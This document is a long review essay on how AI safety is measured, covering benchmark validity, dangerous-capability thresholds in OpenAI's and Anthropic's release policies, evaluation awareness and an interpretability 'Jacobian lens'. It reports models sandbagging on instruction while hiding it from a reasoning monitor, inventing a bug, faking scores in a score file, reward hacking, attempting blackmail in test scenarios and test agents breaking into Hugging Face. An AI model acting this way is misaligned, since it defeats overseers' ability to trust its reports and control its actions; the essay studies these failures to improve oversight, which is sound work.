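Like the bias tests that Desai and colleagues compared, these tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a developer choosing the "safest" model for an agent will pick a different one depending on the test. Llama-3.1-8B's first place is particularly hard to interpret. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small, weak model may score well because it fails. It may also be very cautious, since it called 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. A company that adopted it for its safety score might get an agent that refuses harmful tasks or one that performs tasks poorly.

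Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust small studies, including parts of their own. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analyses as exploratory.

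### Can a safety score rise with capability and still count?

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability, which is an obvious objection to the idea of safetywashing. Patients are safer if a medical chatbot gives true answers, whatever made it truthful. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that if scaling up models will make them more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that scaling will leave unchanged or make worse. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives a hospital no reason to ignore TruthfulQA when choosing a model.

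A correlation also doesn't show that capability produced the safety. Developers with the biggest computing budgets may also do the most safety training. Capability and safety would then rise together, but safety would stop improving if the training stopped. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and for more than half of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, so these shares are rough, but such differences between developers would not appear if safety improved automatically with capability.

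Given the correlation, a rise in some of a model's safety scores does not show that the model is safer overall. WMDP suggests that the extra capability that raises a truthfulness score also brings more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with capability, and noise in a real test also pulls the correlation toward zero. If two runs of a safety test on the same models correlate at $q$, the test's observed correlation with capability can't on average exceed $\sqrt{q}$. So a test with a $q$ of 0.16 would have an average correlation of no more than 0.4, even if it measured nothing except capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability. Developers should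 also report repeatability, because noise could otherwise make a benchmark look independent of capability.

A benchmark can also measure something that is neither safety nor capability. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines six benchmarks that ask whether a request is safe given a picture. In one case from MSSBench, a user wants camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the picture shows a view either from above the rail yard or from the track itself. In the chat section of MSSBench, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger files. A rule that labels a picture unsafe if its longest side is more than 640 pixels, ignoring its content, got 82.3% of 1,200 cases right. It beat four of seven commercial models, tied with two, and lost only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 88.4%. On a corrected set of pictures, the rule did no better than chance and Opus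 5.5 scored 92.0%, so the best model could recognize the danger. In the other five benchmarks, image size did not reveal the answer.

### The case for shared safety tests

Comparing models on safety is still worthwhile. Without shared tests, each developer picks its own, as researchers in recommender systems picked their own datasets and baselines. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) drew on 373 studies and found no single protocol that covered several kinds of safety and was applied consistently to the leading models. Developers differ in the attacks they try, how many attempts they allow and who judges the answers. If one company reports a 2% failure rate and another reports 5%, the gap may only reflect how many attempts the testers made.

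Shared tests detect large differences between models. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which updates a benchmark of requests that government rules and company policies forbid, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Customers and regulators can ask developers about differences this large. There is also some evidence that such tests measure a real property. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models that did less harm on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks better in a separate test with different prompts and a different scoring procedure. The correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for capability, with a wide interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about compliance, not about safety in general.

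Much of the case against a single safety leaderboard also depends on shared tests. Outsiders could find the tests' weaknesses because, as with SWE-bench, the tests were public. The useful reforms are mostly modest: publishing a trivial rule's score next to the models' scores, reporting errors on safe and unsafe items separately, and keeping different kinds of safety in separate columns.

A shared test also needs a clear definition of what it scores. On AIR-BENCH Live, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00, but only because filters on the companies' servers blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those filters do protect customers who use the models through the companies' servers, but the scores don't show how the models would respond to a request that got past the filters.

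## Dangerous-capability tests as a condition of release

Companies put their strictest filters in front of models they think could help someone do severe harm. They identify these models by testing what each one can do with the filters off, and on these tests a low score is reassuring. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards. Getting from a test score to a decision under these policies takes several steps, most of which require human judgement.

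### From a threat to a rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the company released Astra in September, has enough detail to follow one rating from start to finish. The rating begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and what stands in their way. For biology, OpenAI's lower threshold concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. OpenAI supposes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially what people learn only by doing experiments and working out why they failed. A model therefore counts as "High" if it can give such a novice meaningful assistance.

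Nobody can test this by asking novices to make pathogens, so OpenAI uses stand-in tasks. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication so that the model could not answer from memory. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question describes an experiment that failed because of a realistic mistake, and the model has to find the mistake. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", in effect a pass mark. With only twelve people, that figure depends on the scores of two or three of them.

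OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software to elicit the model's capabilities, but its own safety training makes the model refuse some of the questions. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Pass mark (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
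| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on published procedures | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its score is adjusted for the roughly 16 of 60 questions it refused or sidestepped. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and wrote the virology questions, instead leaves refused questions out of the score. Under that rule, Astra would get about 86%, which is also a pass.

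The last two steps are to allow for error and to make a judgement. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. OpenAI also thinks that two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them, and is considering retiring them.

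### A trial with real novices

All of this assumes that a model which answers troubleshooting questions well will also help a novice at the laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps in producing a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four of the novices with models (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) completed the series.

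Written tests from the same period gave a very different impression. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, about twice the 22.1% average of 36 virologists.

So few people finished the series that the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. By a rough calculation, if the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

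The written tests probably overstated how much a mid-2025 model could help a novice. If so, the error was on the safe side, because it led companies to add safeguards early. The trial can't show whether the same is true of Astra, which is a stronger model, and OpenAI writes that laboratory studies may yet change its conclusion. But a pass mark that models cleared in 2025 is of little use for judging how much more dangerous a 2026 model is.

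### When a low score is the good result

An author who wants a publishable gain has no reason to tune the baseline well. A company that wants to release a model is in a similar position with its own dangerous-capability tests. Let $C$ be the best score that anyone could get out of the model, $u$ the amount by which the testers fall short of it, $m$ the margin they add for safety, and $T$ the threshold. The model stays below the threshold if

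$$C - u + m < T$$

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model could score 66 in expert hands. If testers fall 15 points short of that score and add a margin of 5, they will report 56, and the company will release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards. The company chooses the threshold $T$ and the margin $m$, and its own effort determines the shortfall $u$.

In research, a rival with a competing method can gain by retuning the baseline and publishing the result. It is hard to see who would do the same for dangerous-capability tests. Competitors can't test a model before its release, and a company that showed another's model to be more dangerous than claimed would invite the same scrutiny of its own. Governments and independent testers have a reason to check, but they can usually do so only with the developer's permission.

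Dangerous-capability tests also call for different statistics from research benchmarks. Reporting the best of 20 runs exaggerates a research gain, but someone attacking a computer system can discard the 19 failures. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one success 88% of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one for misuse, so a careful researcher's habit of reporting the average would understate the danger.

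These incentives don't prove that anyone tests badly, and OpenAI's stated practice is better than they would predict. Besides counting refusals as successes, it uses versions of the model trained without the usual refusals for its most sensitive biological tests. When the ordinary Astra outscored this version on one of these tests, OpenAI reported the higher score. In hacking tests, it generally credits a model with its best result over several attempts. Its 2024 clean-up of SWE-bench was also partly meant to avoid underrating its models.

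The choice of tests and pass marks is a weaker point. OpenAI's higher threshold for biology, "Critical", covers models that could help experts make novel threats or could make threats without human help. As a proxy, OpenAI uses four prediction problems, mostly built on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra failed all of them.

| What the model has to predict | Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, better version |
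|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat viruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | not given | 12.58 |

OpenAI set the last three pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. But a pass mark that is too high has the same effect as weak elicitation, and there is no independent way to tell whether 0.60 is the right level for the protein test.

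A test that OpenAI is now retiring shows how hard it is to interpret a low score. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Some interim versions worked out the number from a file setting whose name included "single_true". The final Astra scored 0.0%, against 7.6% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing one candidate at random would succeed about 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra dealt with not knowing the number more than what it knows about proteins. Someone who checked only whether the score was below the old pass mark of 30% would have found it reassuring.

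A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether it would sandbag unprompted.

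### What outside testers found

If OpenAI had tested half-heartedly, outside testers should have got higher scores. SecureBio, which had access to Astra before release with the production filters off, got 57.8% on the virology questions, within the range of OpenAI's own two figures. On other tasks, it saw gains that mostly hadn't shown up on OpenAI's prediction problems. When it asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's results suggest that OpenAI's four problems leave out some of what is improving, though they don't show that Astra is Critical in biology.

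OpenAI's own tests showed stronger cybersecurity abilities in Astra than outside tests did. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra without internet access, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI a much weaker case for a Critical rating.

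So the argument about incentives fails in the area where it can be checked most closely. One possible reason is that customers also want models that are good at finding security flaws. OpenAI sells this skill to defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and a high score advertises the product. There is no such market for help with pathogens, so the pressure to test weakly should be greater in biology. OpenAI also tests biology mainly with question sets and prediction problems, whereas its security experts let Astra pursue an open-ended goal for hours without guidance.

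Safer testing can also lower the score. OpenAI tightened the controls on its hacking tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face during one in July 2026. For Astra, it used an updated version of the benchmark from that test, which keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing software. These precautions are sensible, but they also remove tools a real attacker would have.

### OpenAI's ratings from "High" to "Critical"

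| Date | Model | Area | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical |

Under a precautionary rating, OpenAI adds safeguards when it acknowledges that it can't rule out danger, without first having to show that the model is dangerous. This makes up for some of the uncertainty in the tests. It also weakens the incentive to test badly, since a poor test is a poor basis for ruling out danger.

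OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) applied this reasoning to Astra after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

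By September the standard tests could not help to decide this. OpenAI had retired the two benchmarks it used for the High rating because they were saturated. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company worried about contamination and built a fresh set from 20 flaws made public more recently. The worry was justified, because in one ExploitBench task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead. On the fresh set, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

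The rating rested mainly on the experts' trials. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer it. In the browser trial, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. If they had stopped the trial after a day, they would have recorded a failure. In the operating system trial, Astra succeeded within 12 hours.

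In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said Astra can develop attacks "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Strictly, one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, even with Irregular's findings added. OpenAI seems to have gone somewhat beyond its evidence, erring on the side of caution.

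OpenAI released the model two days after rating it Critical. Crossing a threshold therefore determines which safeguards the company must have in place, but does not stop a release. OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to build the safeguards. It supported the decision partly with a benchmark on which higher scores are better. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark has all the weaknesses of other safety benchmarks, so judging the safeguards, the hardest part of the decision, depends partly on tests that the capability rating was never meant to cover. OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

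OpenAI's third area is a model's ability to speed up AI research itself, where Astra stayed below High. On a test made from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix, Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold. With so few items, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. OpenAI had dropped one older test in this area because models were scoring near its maximum, and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

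### Anthropic after the tests saturated

Anthropic ran out of useful tests of AI research ability earlier in 2026. Its tests were designed to rule out a dangerous capability, so a high score left the question open. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, reports that one set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up in a task scored by how much faster the model could make something run. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer rule the capability out cleanly. According to the post, Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on their general impressions.

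The staff survey had only 16 respondents. Even if all of them had answered no, up to about 17% of similar colleagues might have said yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger problems are that the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and that they had to imagine what it might do with better tools. But they also used it every day on the work in question, which a benchmark can only imitate. Most sciences rely on this kind of organic evaluation by peers, although here the peers all have the same employer.

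In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on the model's safety tests, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the release was correct but that the process behind it "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

Anthropic responded by relying less on a judgement of exactly how capable the model was. When it released the previous model, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", as its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 confirms. Anthropic explained that such a report would let it comply with its policy without having to make that difficult and subjective judgement. OpenAI's precautionary ratings follow a similar logic.

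The version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 goes further and requires regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models and safeguards together and considers test scores alongside other evidence. Anthropic ended the first report by weighing the overall risks against the benefits, including the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier of AI, which the company cannot judge neutrally.

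Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page report, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic had also changed its policy's thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons since the first Risk Report. Changing a threshold just as models approach it looks suspicious, though there can be good reasons to do so. Anthropic lists both changes near the beginning of the report.

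According to another forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the policy defines the dramatic speed-up that would cross the research threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". No fixed test can measure this. Suppose a laboratory doubles its output but also hires 60% more researchers. If output grows in line with staff, AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.25 times, but that figure depends entirely on a guess about what the new staff would have achieved without AI.

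Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, places the model in category CB-1, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, but outside CB-2, which covers novel ones. Anthropic based the CB-2 judgement on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. On research ability, Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 to be level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly above it, and far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. Its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

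Comparing each model with the last is sensible if the earlier judgement was sound, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to the new model. Anthropic had made a similar comparison in July, when it judged the research ability of Claude Opus 5 comparable to that of Mythos 5. A long enough series of modest differences could carry a model past a threshold without any single comparison looking alarming, so somebody has to check models against the threshold itself from time to time. The disqualifying weaknesses are better evidence than the comparison because they are specific, and evaluators can check whether later models overcome them.

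Outsiders have checked some of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as evaluators that tested the model before release, and Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its verdict on the model's research ability. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave METR far more than a score to review, so it could examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

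### Outside assessments of the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

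The specific gaps matter more than the scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or used similar phrases. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together. Some commitments had weakened over time with no clear justification.

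These results predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Stelling and colleagues score companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and they check whether a commitment is present without judging its quality. A company could therefore rise in this ranking by writing more commitments. Aviation is a demanding comparison, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, because it has had decades to learn from accidents.

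The law is beginning to rely on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies a reason to follow their policies, but also to word them vaguely.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders should stop relying on companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors to have secure access to confidential information and to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use such information. On their four-level scale of assurance, the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations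 that test or audit AI, including METR, and would probably get more work if companies took the advice. The facts about access are still hard to dispute, since OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies as well as single models, and an episode in Anthropic's August report supports them. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. The rating had been cautious and the promised safeguard existed, but no test of the model's capabilities could have revealed that the safeguard was switched off for those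 users.

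## Proposals to judge safety by understanding the model

The tests that companies run before releasing a model record what it does, or what it can do when testers try to draw out its abilities. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in his post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that developers should also have to show evaluators that they understand what sort of model their training produced, and why.

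Suppose a company reports that its chatbot told customers the truth in all of 1,000 test conversations. An ordinary evaluator can rerun the conversations to confirm the figure, but Hubinger's evaluator would also ask why the company expects the chatbot to tell the truth in situations nobody tested. The answer might draw on the training data, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it computes an answer. Hubinger wanted the standard to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and to require more as models become more capable, so he would pair it with capability tests. He didn't want it to prescribe a method, partly because the best methods may change.

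### Why behaviour might not be enough

Hubinger was fairly happy with behavioural tests of capability. If testers suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can train it on the task. Training penalises every wrong answer, so the model would have to resist the training to keep hiding the skill, which he thought would be very difficult. Training can't check alignment in the same way, because a model that only pretends to be honest already gives the answers that training rewards. He returned to this distinction a few months later in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023).

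The reassuring half of this argument holds only if testers do the extra training. In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, Astra followed an instruction to score low, which shows how far a score can fall when testers only ask questions.

Hubinger also worried that if regulators and companies defined safety by outside behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to work on how to train honest models. Training a model that doesn't try to evade detection may be easier than catching a capable one that does. He still wanted to keep behavioural tests, because they catch many ordinary failures and might turn up an early example of a deceptive model for researchers to study.

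### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It causes a measurement problem even if nobody knows why it occurs. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $r_0$ the rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and $r_1$ the rate in the others. Testers then measure

$$\hat{r} = a\,r_0 + (1-a)\,r_1$$

while the public, who are not running tests, mostly get something close to $r_1$. Suppose $r_1$ is 5% and $r_0$ is zero. If the model recognises the test in 20% of runs, testers measure 4%. If the next version recognises it in 80% of runs, they measure 1%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by three quarters, although nothing had changed for users. Running more tests would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number.

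If $r_0$ is zero, testers can correct the figure by dividing it by $1-a$. But they have to know $a$, and the easiest way to estimate it is to count how often the model writes that it may be in a test. That count could be too low, because a model could recognise a test without writing so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, treat evaluation awareness as one of several reasons why behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. They mainly criticise safety tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when software gave them tools. They propose checking each test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A deception test that flags 18 of 20 such models detects at least something,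 but if it flags only two, a new model's good result means very little. They concede that this check does not cover a model that chooses its answers to mislead the testers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young prefer behavioural tests to Hubinger's alternative for now. They think that researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to base rigorous safety evaluations on them, and that practically all useful assessments are behavioural.

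### The comparison with medicines

Hubinger wrote that no other industry considers it normal to deploy powerful systems without understanding them, a complaint much like the one in the 2017 "alchemy" speech. Medicine is a counterexample. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work and are acceptably safe, and companies need not explain the mechanism.

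The comparison is a good defence of behavioural evidence in general, but it is weaker for alignment. A drug acts the same way in a trial as it does after it goes on sale. Investigators hide who is getting the drug from patients and doctors, because their expectations can change the result. Testers may have to hide the test from the language model itself, because it may behave differently if it detects one. Drug regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and a bad reaction in one patient does not usually spread to others. The comparison therefore works best for harms that are fairly common and that a company can notice and correct after release.

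Researchers can run the same language model thousands of times in slightly different situations and change its internals between runs, which is an advantage over studying patients. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that serious behavioural science could be very powerful for AI, especially if AI systems do much of the work. It also recommends using tools for looking inside models.

### Reading words the model has not said

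Anthropic published one such tool in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences.

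At each layer $\ell$ and each position $t$ in the text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. By the last layer, these numbers determine the next word. The researchers wanted to know what the numbers in the middle layers would lead the model to say, so they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the last layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one text. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers call this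 method the Jacobian lens. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the request or the answer.

The researchers then applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's pre-release alignment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, a user asked the model to find a bug in some code. It failed, and decided to insert a false bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before its text mentioned deception. In another case, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

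In these cases, people already knew from the transcripts that the model had misbehaved. Judging how useful the lens is also requires knowing how often it shows "fake" when nothing is wrong. The researchers came closer to answering this by comparing a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks (reward hacking) with a clean version on 40 ordinary coding requests. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten. At the point where the model began its reply with "I", the lens showed essentially none of these words for the clean version and many for the cheating version, although nothing in the requests invited cheating. Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it.

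The signal was already substantial before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only read invented documents about cheating. This could be an early warning, or it could mean that the lens partly shows what a model has recently read about. The lens showed nothing in any version on requests that did not involve code, so an auditor who did not try coding requests would have found nothing. In another model, which researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

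### An experiment on evaluation awareness

The lens also gives some evidence about $a$, the share of runs in which a model recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers used an invented scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. With 95% confidence, the true rate of attempted blackmail is at most about 1.7%. The researchers then removed from the model's internal state the directions that the lens associates with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". After this change, the model wrote that the situation was a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

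The rate of zero was therefore misleading about what the model might do. But the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs without those directions, so its refusals did not depend only on recognising the test.

The figures also suggest that written statements undercount how often the model recognised the test. In about 52 of the original runs, the model did not mention a test, and it did not resort to blackmail in any of them. At the altered model's 7% rate, the chance of that would have been only about 2%. Either the model often recognised the test without writing so, or removing the directions did more than remove recognition. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, before the model had written anything, which supports the first explanation. The second is also plausible, because the removed directions included some for "experiment" and "testing", which a model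 may need for other kinds of reasoning.

The researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring alignment. A model might carry out a well-practised bad behaviour automatically, and the key concepts might then never show up in the lens. The lens also names only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, and at some points nobody can make sense of its output.

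### Interpretability needs scores too

Researchers still have to show that a tool like this works, and they usually do so by scoring it. They compared the cheating and clean models by counting words from a fixed list over 40 requests. If several laboratories competed on such comparisons, they could overfit them as others have overfitted benchmarks. Developers might also train models until the lens shows reassuring words. Anthropic's researchers found that they could change what the lens shows by training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved, and the improvement partly reversed when they removed the implanted concepts. This is a promising way to train models, but if a company trains on the lens, the lens loses some of its value as an independent check.

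Scores for a tool also don't measure how well anyone understands a particular model, as Hubinger pointed out when discussing auditing games. In these games, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team uses its tools to look for it. A team might do well at the game and still understand little about the next model it has to approve.

### How much understanding is enough?

Hubinger called the lack of a definition a major obstacle and rejected the available candidates. One was causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of a network's behaviour. Researchers scramble the parts of the network that should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the behaviour survives. But the explanation "every part of the network matters" always passes, because it leaves nothing to scramble. A reader replied that the nonprofit Redwood Research was trying a version that penalises long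 explanations and lets an opponent challenge them.

Another option was to ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations. They could do this without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching it. Testers also cannot create every situation in advance. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could in principle behave well until it saw those primes, and no tester could produce them. Real triggers would probably be more ordinary, such as convincing evidence that the model is no longer supervised, but testers might find these just as hard to fake.

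Hubinger and his readers suggested some partial standards in the comments. One would let developers fix a failure only by removing training data, which would show that they know what the model learned from which data. For a large model, this could mean repeating the whole training run, which would be too expensive to do often. Another would require a company to explain every failure. Hubinger thought that explaining all past failures would be quite a high bar, though this standard works only while failures are small enough to recover from. It is also the easiest of these ideas to apply, since developers need to do nothing until a failure occurs.

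### Arguments instead of scores

Companies have begun to adopt a less demanding idea, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to developers of the most advanced models, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training, so a company would have to give an explanation before the model had any users.

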